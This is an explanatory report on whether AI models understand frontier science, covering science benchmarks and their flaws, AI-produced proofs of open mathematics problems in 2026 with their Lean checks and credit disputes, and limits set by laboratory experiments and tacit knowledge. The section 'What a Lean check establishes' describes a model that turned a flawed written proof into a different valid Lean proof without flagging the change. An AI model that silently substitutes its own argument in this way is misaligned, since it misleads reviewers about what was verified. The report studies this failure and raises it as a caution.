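When models scored above 90% on older tests, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* presents the test as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The leading models did poorly on it in January 2025. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, both with tools.

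It is hard to know how far scores can rise above 65%. Even a system with perfect knowledge would lose many marks in chemistry and biology because of the faulty official answers. But the questions are public, and a system with web access might come across the answers. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions to detect models that have adapted to the public ones. Artificial Analysis has switched to a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

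### Grading a research task

FrontierScience, which Wang and colleagues built at OpenAI, has two sets of questions. Former olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote the 100 olympiad problems, which have short answers. Doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote the 60 research problems, each a piece of real research that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems.

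Each research problem comes with a 10-point rubric that lists specific things a good answer must contain. Answers earn points for intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. At least two other experts review each problem, and GPT-5 grades the answers. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least seven points.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes an example question on how changing certain nitrogen atoms in nickel phthalocyanine, a relative of common blue and green dyes, affects the molecule's electrons, spectrum and reactions. To earn one of the points, an answer has to explain how replacing sodium ions with larger potassium or caesium ions changes which product forms. An answer that names the reaction but not this factor gets half a point. OpenAI shows the marking for six points, of which the sample answer earns only 2.5. It reads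 like a competent review article, discussing how such changes usually affect molecules of this kind, but it misses what happens in this particular one.

GPT-5.2's 25% doesn't measure how much of the necessary knowledge it has, because under the seven-point rule a model that earned six points on every problem would score zero. Nobody knows how people would score, because Wang and colleagues did not test any. A chemist would probably fail most of the physics problems, and perhaps many of the chemistry problems outside her specialty. The scores are also somewhat lower because the team discarded or rewrote problems that OpenAI's internal models did well on. Grading may have introduced errors too. Wang and colleagues report that model and human graders did not differ meaningfully when they used the rubrics, but a grader can't catch misconceptions it shares with the model it is grading.

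Newer scores are patchy. *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a table on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4% in May 2026, with GPT-5.2 still at 25.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3%. Seed-2.0-Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 is about eight points, or five problems out of 60. With so few problems, the standard error of a 25% score is between five and six points, so this is weak evidence of progress.

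### Unpublished physics problems

CritPt (pronounced "critical point") has a longer record. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 physicists turned their own research into 71 unpublished problems, each of which took over 40 hours of expert work. The physicists consider the problems comparable to warm-up exercises for a new graduate student. Each answer is a precise number, a formula or a working program, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. In one problem, the solver must work out how accurately a small quantum computer can prepare a certain state if each operation fails with probability *p*. The answer is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in *p*. The answers to 70 of the problems are private.

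In September 2025 GPT-5 solved 5.7% of those 70 problems, or 12.6% with a programming environment and web search. No other model got above 2%. Zhu and colleagues also broke the problems into smaller steps. GPT-5 without tools got 15.3% of the steps right when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 20.0% when given the correct answer to each previous step. So it failed mainly because the individual steps were too hard, and errors carried over from earlier steps explained only a small part of the failures.

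They suggested that the benchmark could remain difficult for new generations of models "for a substantial amount of time". The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon reached 9.1%. GPT-5.5 Pro later scored 30.6%, and by late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 35.7% without an agent program, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. This is about six times GPT-5's original score from little more than a year earlier.

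The way a system organises its work matters too. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, an agent program that runs on top of an existing model, raised Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4% without changing its weights. Kimi probably already had much of the physics it needed but was not using it. If understanding is defined as the ability to use knowledge, the agent understood more physics than the model alone did.

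### Questions tied to research projects

Song and colleagues designed the SDE ("scientific discovery evaluation") benchmark around tasks that arise in research. Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics each defined roughly ten scenarios, such as planning the synthesis of a molecule, and each of the 1,125 questions belongs to one of these scenarios. The best scores in late 2025 were 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. GPT-5, which had the top scores in materials science and physics, scored 86% on GPQA Diamond.

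These averages hide large differences within a field. GPT-5 scored 85% at planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but 23% at working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a routine way of checking what a reaction has produced. If a project needs one correct answer of each kind and the two are independent, GPT-5 will get both right about 20% of the time (0.85 × 0.23). Organic chemists learn both skills in the same training, so a chemist's high score on one is much stronger evidence of ability in the other than a model's is.

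The leading models from four companies also tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. On four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic links), all four models made the same mistake. Taking a vote among several models won't fix errors like these. Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data cause them. One plausible source is a gap in the literature.

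They also saw signs of a plateau on discovery tasks, with diminishing returns from longer reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from "medium" to "high" changed its score by two points or less in three fields, though chemistry rose from 53% to 60%. All of these models date from 2025, and scores on CritPt have risen since, so the plateau may not have lasted.

### Progress by field

Scores in different fields are hard to compare because test writers choose how hard to make the questions. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scores 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, even though both cover biology. Small samples can also make comparisons within a single benchmark unreliable. On FrontierScience's research problems, models did best in chemistry and worst in physics, but each field has only 20 problems.

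Comparing how much the same two models differ on each test is more informative. The scores below are OpenAI's own, for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column shows the share of the gap between Sol's score and 100% that Astra closed.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
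| Terminal-Bench Science | Computing tasks from several sciences | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% | 7% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

This fits the idea that training on checkable answers drives progress. A program can verify answers to FrontierMath, which the next section covers, and each task in Terminal-Bench Science has its own automatic tests. The gains in medicine and the life sciences were far smaller. But the comparison covers only two models from one company, and Astra also improved a great deal at operating computers, which would help on Terminal-Bench Science in any subject. Faulty answer keys may also make a score of 100% impossible on some of the tests.

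Several fields have few or no benchmark scores to compare. FrontierScience, CritPt and SDE give no separate scores for earth science, ecology or any social science. Terminal-Bench Science includes earth science, but its 70 tasks also cover the life, physical, mathematical and engineering sciences. Humanity's Last Exam has some questions on the social sciences. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* has an "Economics Index" that combines four general tests, covering factual recall, office work, long documents and academic questions. None of them was designed to test whether a model can follow a dispute among economists.

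Most large tests in medicine don't measure whether a model understands the frontier of the field. HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 conversations about health against criteria that physicians wrote. It is a good test of medical advice, but a model could pass it and still be unable to explain why two groups of cardiologists interpret the same trial differently.

The fields without serious frontier tests tend to be those where answers are hardest to check, so they also offer the least material for this kind of training. A forecast based on benchmark scores will therefore overrepresent the sciences in which AI does best. FrontierScience's own olympiad set has a similar bias, with more physics and chemistry than biology, because answers in those subjects can more easily be given as a number or an expression.

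### What a high score can establish

GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so a model's training data may include them or discussions of them. A correct answer may then show only that the model memorized it. CritPt keeps its answers private, which reduces this risk, but a developer can still read the problems and hire physicists to solve them. CritPt's grading server accepts only complete sets of answers, at most ten sets per account per day, which makes it hard to find the answers by trial and error.

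Question format also affects the score. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 56.9% on open-ended questions and 69.5% on multiple-choice ones. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, guessing at random on the ones it couldn't solve would have raised its score from 56.9% to about 68%, so guessing could account for nearly all of the difference. The gap was much larger in one of the six categories, where it scored 36% on open-ended questions and 79% on multiple-choice ones. The open-ended scores are probably more relevant to research, because scientists rarely have a list of options that is sure to contain the right answer.

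Scores can rise while the models stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores across the tests it had updated, because its grading had become more robust. So a difference of a point or two between models tested months apart may mean very little.

These objections are serious for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but much less so for CritPt. Its problems were new, the answers are private and almost impossible to guess, and Zhu and colleagues avoided choosing problems because a particular model failed them. Choosing problems that way gives a benchmark an artificially low starting score, which can make later models seem to improve quickly. GPT-5's few successes weren't luck either, since with tools it averaged 12.6% over five runs and solved 10.0% of the problems consistently. So the rise from 5.7% to 35.7% is good evidence that models have become much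 better at applying known physics to new cases, which is part of understanding.

It is less clear how close this comes to a specialist's understanding. CritPt problems come with a defined question, fixed assumptions and a guarantee that an answer exists, whereas a physicist at the frontier has none of these. CritPt doesn't grade the reasoning, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model could identify when the method would fail, and the model may apply the same concept inconsistently in the next problem. Predicting the outcome of a real experiment, which the SciPredict benchmark tests, is a different skill.

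A low score is also an unreliable sign that a model won't be useful. When Song and colleagues had models propose hypotheses, run simulations and revise their ideas over a whole project, the models sometimes did well even though they had scored poorly on the separate skills involved. Feedback from the simulations let them recover from mistakes that would have lost them marks on an exam.

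## New results in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems began solving large numbers of open problems in mathematics. Unlike the benchmarks described so far, these problems had no answer keys.

Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the set saturated. The rise is too large for corrections to the problems to explain, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile cut the set from 50 problems to 43 and corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

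### The August results

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an internal version of Astra. Each result solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem.

One result is the first example of a non-sofic group, which is, roughly, a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finite sets cannot closely approximate. Another result concerns Ramsey numbers. Suppose every pair of guests at a party is joined by a thread in one of *k* colours. The Ramsey number is the smallest number of guests that guarantees some three of them are joined by threads of a single colour. Astra proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in *k*.

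OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts and Lean proofs of all ten results with no step left unproven, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The dispute has been over credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results use ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that OpenAI effectively plagiarised his work on packing balls into high-dimensional boxes. OpenAI first said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, then later changed the wording.

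The company said the cost was less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

### A fluid that blows up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1 here) with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* and an outside force *f*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

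The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made these equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A solver could win by proving that smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth, or by finding one that breaks down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced such a breakdown. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

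It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, because rearranging the first equation for *f* gives the force that would produce any incompressible flow. But when the speed becomes infinite, this force normally does too. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward as it grows longer and thinner. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Since a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, this result can't settle whether an unforced fluid could also break down.

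Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already used this strategy to build singularities, stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions in what they call an "infinite cascade". But the forces they used were not smooth enough to qualify for the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work, as did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had announced an AI-assisted singularity for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

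OpenAI's agents took 88 hours. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. People steered the work. They chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved it, assigned some groups to prove smoothness and others to disprove it, moved agents over once the Euler problem was solved, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

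GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem* reports that, to award the prize, the Clay Institute also requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize money. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from work he and Alpöge did using the company's products. OpenAI denies seeing that work before its release, though it can't rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped to improve its models.

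### What a Lean check establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated in the code, provided that nobody has added an extra assumption and the software has no relevant bug. People still have to confirm that the coded statement means what mathematicians intended. The check also covers only the proof in the code, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a model can produce a correct formal proof from an incorrect informal one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, along with a bad proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the code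 had passed would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

This happens because a model translates a written proof by drafting code with the proof as a guide, running Lean, and revising until Lean accepts the code. Nothing in this process checks whether the code still follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, the model can finish only by finding a different proof.

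They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the code uses *m* + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of points *k*, whereas the code uses a fourth power, which requires the extra derivative. In a later step that bounds an effect of the pressure, the code proves a different inequality by a substantially different argument.

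The mismatch is probably harmless to the theorem. The functions in that lemma have derivatives of every order, so requiring a fifth one makes little difference. Anders Hansen believes the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper, because the code doesn't show that it is correct. They make no claim about whether the proof is correct.

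They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians resolve the ambiguities in ordinary papers every day. The practical obstacle is the labour involved. They called checking just these two passages by hand "delicate and highly time consuming".

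### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. Techno-Science reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the selected output into 372 families. A family may contain several proofs of one result, or consequences of it. The average selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computing in ChatGPT Pro. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which included an instruction to solve the problem even if it was "open".

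One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on one vertical line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region at the edge that gets thinner higher up, and the manuscript claims to exclude them from a strip of constant width. In November Alpöge published a Lean proof of the full hypothesis, as Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports. Another manuscript claims to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with about *n*³ for the school method and roughly *n*^2.37 for the previous record, although the new method is not yet practical. A third claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems.

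Experts began to find faults almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Together these made up 2.4% of the manuscripts. The true error rate is at least that high, because few people can have read most of the manuscripts by then. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions at the time, but those in the three withdrawn manuscripts did not.

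It is tempting to divide 372 by 4,000 and say that the model solves 9% of open problems. There are several things wrong with that figure:

- The numerator counts families, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 4,000 problems a family covers. Some families contain only partial progress.
- OpenAI selected what to publish. It may have left out correct but dull solutions, which would make 9% too low.
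- Many of the results had no formal check. If each family has one main result and only the formalised ones count, the figure falls to about 156 out of 4,000, or 4%.
- The 4,000 are not a random sample of open problems. A list rich in obscure questions that few people had tried would produce a higher rate than a list of famous ones.
- The number of attempts varied. The zeta-function result was among the few that took more than one prompt, and more attempts on the failures might have turned some of them into successes.

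The three-hour average has a similar flaw, since it covers only the selected results and omits the computing spent on failures. Even so, a 4% success rate would be extraordinary. No mathematician could expect to solve 156 of 4,000 open problems in fields from number theory to mathematical physics by spending an afternoon on each.

AGMAI, an advisory panel that OpenAI had set up, later recommended that AI companies publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. That would provide part of the information needed to work out the total number of attempts, and so the success rate. A full list of the problems, with the number of attempts at each, would provide most of the rest.

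### Three claims from 26 October

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and released each in a different way, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes.

The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture describes how waves even out when averaged over time. If it holds in every dimension, so does the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about how little room a thin needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had already proved the Kakeya conjecture in up to three dimensions. OpenAI posted the manuscript for anyone to examine and explain but appointed no reviewers, so this result has had less organised scrutiny than the other two.

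The second result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula built from three-term clauses can be made true by some setting of its *n* true-or-false variables. Trying every setting means checking 2ⁿ of them, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least *c*ⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than 1. Hundreds of papers assume it. OpenAI says its model found an algorithm whose running time falls below *c*ⁿ for every such *c* once *n* is large enough. The model found the argument on 16 October and had a Lean version a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026).

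Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are examining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Anthropic has announced another disproof. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described both as claims. Neither would settle whether P equals NP. Readers have begun to work through the argument, and *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlines it roughly for a general audience.

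In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examines how large a formula must be before the algorithm helps, without assessing whether the proof is correct. The version that achieves the proof's main bound tries every setting of the variables unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. So the result could overturn an assumption behind hundreds of theorems without speeding up any practical computation. Szeider also confirms that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the main one.

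The third claim is that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are very accurate, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Showing this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's proof does not address the second half.

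OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists under David Gross. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

Their later account shows how much depended on people. Lean had correctly verified the formal theorem OpenAI first offered, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. On 25 November, after complaints about secrecy,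 they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed.

*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog at Columbia University's mathematics department, disputes that the result solves half of the Millennium problem. OpenAI described one of the additional constructions as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", which the post calls fraudulent because that construction has no Higgs field. The committee has published only incomplete assessments of the additional constructions, so its approval doesn't address the second criticism.

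### Which problems the models solve

Soon after the August release, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, looked for a pattern in the results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026), he notes that nearly all of the most famous ones were counterexamples, single objects that show a general claim to be false, and asks why.

The logical form of the statements can't be the reason. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two ways of measuring length that differ about as much as possible. Both statements have the form "for every *n* there exist…", yet mathematicians would call the first a theorem and the second an example. Proving almost anything also involves searching for an object, such as the right lemma or quantity to track.

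Gowers suspects that the models' real strengths are wide knowledge and speed, which suit certain ways of finding examples. A system can run through a stock of standard objects, build one piece by piece, or show that a random one will probably work. Other ways require what he calls a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is making progress. A mathematician might try to prove the opposite and study where the attempt fails, or repeatedly correct a bad guess.

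Good judgment about which steps to try matters because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of a proof. If a proof takes ten steps with ten plausible options at each, there are ten billion paths, and a fast enough computer might get through them. With thirty steps there are 10³⁰, too many for any computer. A mathematician who can correctly dismiss eight of the ten options at each step has about a thousand paths left in the first case and about a billion in the second.

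He admits that his evidence is informal. Experts are often amazed by an AI proof, then realise that someone in the field could have found it with a small hint. When he discusses open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often gets the reply that it has reduced the question to a narrower one, which stops sounding promising after the fifth time. He suggests that models may be slow to improve because published proofs leave out the dead ends, and because a system that can run a huge search gains little by pruning it. He still thinks they will probably overcome this quite soon. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method completely unlike anything he had thought of trying.

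One of Gowers's arguments was soon out of date. He had said that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, they would be fast enough to produce far more results than had appeared so far. Two months later many more results had appeared, including general theorems such as the zero-free strip.

His guess about how the models work has held up better. The Navier–Stokes flow extended a strategy two people had devised a few years earlier. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, similarly sorts AI's successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Progress has also been uneven across mathematics. Thomas Bloom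 of the University of Manchester told Physics World in May that as far as he knew, AI hadn't done anything interesting in category theory, one of the most abstract branches.

### What a solved problem says about understanding

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. To solve it, the model has to apply the field's methods to a new case, and often to go beyond where those methods stop working. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa invented the cascade and knew exactly what it lacked, but OpenAI's agents produced the smooth force. If understanding is the ability to use a body of knowledge, this is strong evidence of it. The evidence is stronger because one model obtained results in so many branches of mathematics that a narrow trick is an unlikely explanation.

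A system that makes mediocre guesses can look brilliant if it has a good way to check them. Suppose that each line of attack has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, and that a system tries 10,000 independent ones. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or more than 99%. Anyone who sees only the successful proof will credit the system with insight it may not have. However, random strings of symbols would never prove anything about fluids, so a system that succeeds once in 2,000 tries already has a good idea of what might work.

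The results themselves contain better evidence that something is missing. On 24 November OpenAI published a long paper claiming that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. While reading it, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found that an intermediate step appears to answer a question open since the early 1970s. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the step shows that a general logic circuit for detecting duplicates in a list must grow faster than the list. If it holds up, it will be among the most important known results of its kind, but outside experts had not confirmed it by early December.

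OpenAI had not presented the step as a discovery, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed. A specialist who proved it would have put it in the title. The paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis similarly omits the astronomical size at which its algorithm begins to help, which Szeider had to work out. These omissions show that the model can produce an important result without flagging its importance. It might still recognize the importance if somebody raised it, since a request for a proof doesn't call for commentary.

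The written proofs leave the same doubt. Martínez-Zoroa, a leading expert on the Navier–Stokes problem, told Mint that OpenAI's 166-page paper was "a bit of a Frankenstein of different parts of research". Twenty-eight Fields medallists have signed a declaration on the risks of solutions that nobody understands. Researchers have still built on OpenAI's results in one or two cases, so at least some of the proofs contain ideas that people can extract.

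The solved problems are also a biased sample of a field's questions, because they are the ones the model could solve. An examiner would learn more by asking what-if questions about a single proof. Mathematicians have long known that Navier–Stokes flows in two dimensions stay smooth, so the examiner could ask which step of the vortex construction fails in two dimensions, or what happens to the blow-up if the force is a little weaker or the fluid a little thicker. A specialist who had written the proof could answer such questions at the blackboard. As of late October, OpenAI had not released the model that wrote it, so outsiders could not test the model this way.

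## Learning from experiments and from unwritten know-how

In mathematics, an AI system can try a proof, have Lean check it and try again, all on a computer. But biologists, chemists and experimental physicists extend the frontiers of their fields by measuring things, which takes time, money, materials and often manual skill.

### Checking an answer in a laboratory

Testing protein designs is much slower than checking mathematical answers. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which two Claude models designed small proteins meant to latch on to a target protein, which is how many medicines work. Each design session lasted 24 or 48 hours. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins, which takes weeks. The whole campaign yielded 1,320 tested designs, whereas a program can compare that many mathematical answers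 with stored ones in a moment.

Slow checks limit training as well as discovery, because few laboratories could test the huge number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Developers can use experiments that others have already done, but even that is expensive. Scale AI's SciPredict benchmark has 405 questions about published experiments. Preparing the questions took 7,380 hours of expert labour and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

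Experiments can also give unclear answers, a problem that mathematicians rarely have with a Lean proof. A cell culture may die because the hypothesis was wrong or because somebody contaminated the dish. The sociologist Harry Collins described an extreme case, which he called the experimenters' regress. In the 1970s, physicists needed a good detector to settle their dispute over Joseph Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves. But the obvious sign of a good detector was that it gave the right result, and they disagreed about what the right result was. They had to argue instead about calibration, statistics and one another's competence.

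### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher. One of his examples was cycling. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, and the sharpness of the turn is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner to ride. Polanyi thought scientists depend on skills like this when they use instruments and interpret what they see.

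In the early 1970s, Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. None of the groups he studied got one working from published papers alone, or with help from a go-between who had not built one. The successful groups had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, though some groups failed even with that contact.

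One obstacle was that the wires joining a large capacitor to the laser's electrodes had to be short, but a circuit diagram shows only what connects to what. A builder could follow the diagram perfectly and still build a laser that didn't work, because putting the heavy capacitor in a convenient place could make the wires too long. Early builders had short wires because they had copied an existing layout, without knowing that the length mattered.

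In a 2010 book, Collins distinguishes several reasons why knowledge stays unwritten. People may keep it secret, not realise that others lack it, or, as with the wire, not know that it matters. Bodily skill, such as the cyclist's, is hard to put into words. Collins gives most weight to what he calls *collective* tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by taking part in a community. In a laboratory, it would include a sense of which groups' measurements to trust and how much noise is acceptable. He thinks machines could in principle reproduce bodily skill, because a body is a kind of mechanism, but he thinks nobody knows how to give them collective knowledge.

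A language model that has read every paper on TEA lasers starts in the same position as the unsuccessful British groups, though with far more background physics. It might work out that long wires slow the discharge, but it would still have to identify the wires as a possible problem, among hundreds of other details that the papers leave out.

### Predicting what an experiment will show

People who know how a system behaves should sometimes be able to predict the result of an experiment on it. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments from descriptions of them. The experiments come from 33 specialties in physics, biology and chemistry. The team used only papers published after 31 March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and switched off web search.

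The models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts answering questions in their own specialties got about 20%. Both scores are poor. Two fifths of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options, so guessing at random on those and leaving the rest blank would score 10% to 13% if each has one correct option. Researchers often run an experiment because nobody can predict the result, so the experts' low score doesn't mean they lacked understanding.

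The experts did know which results they could predict. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. Models also gave ratings, but they got around 20% right whatever the rating. So if a laboratory asked a model about 100 planned experiments, it would get about 20 correct predictions with no way to tell which they were. An expert might pick out 15 experiments as predictable and be right about 12, and the laboratory could then spend its money on the other 85.

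That 80% probably comes from a small part of the test. Since the experts averaged only about 20% overall, they can't have given the top rating to more than about a quarter of the questions. But the models also did better on questions that the experts had rated feasible, so the ratings contain information about the experiments, not just about the experts.

Missing facts explain only some of the models' errors. When Sehwag and colleagues added expert-selected background knowledge to the prompt, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. Separate questioning showed that every model's knowledge already included more than 70% of these facts, yet most models did better when the prompt restated the facts they already had than when it left them out. Background that the models wrote themselves usually made their predictions worse. The models had much of the relevant knowledge but failed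 to pick it out, which is a failure of understanding as defined here. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date.

For example, biologists have built specialised networks to predict how a cell responds when researchers switch a gene off or turn it up. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups therefore trained large networks on gene activity in millions of cells, much as developers train language models on text, hoping the networks would learn how genes affect one another.

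In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five of these large models, and two other neural networks, with deliberately crude rules. For a change to two genes at once, the rule was to add up the effects that each change has alone:

effect of changing A and B = effect of changing A + effect of changing B

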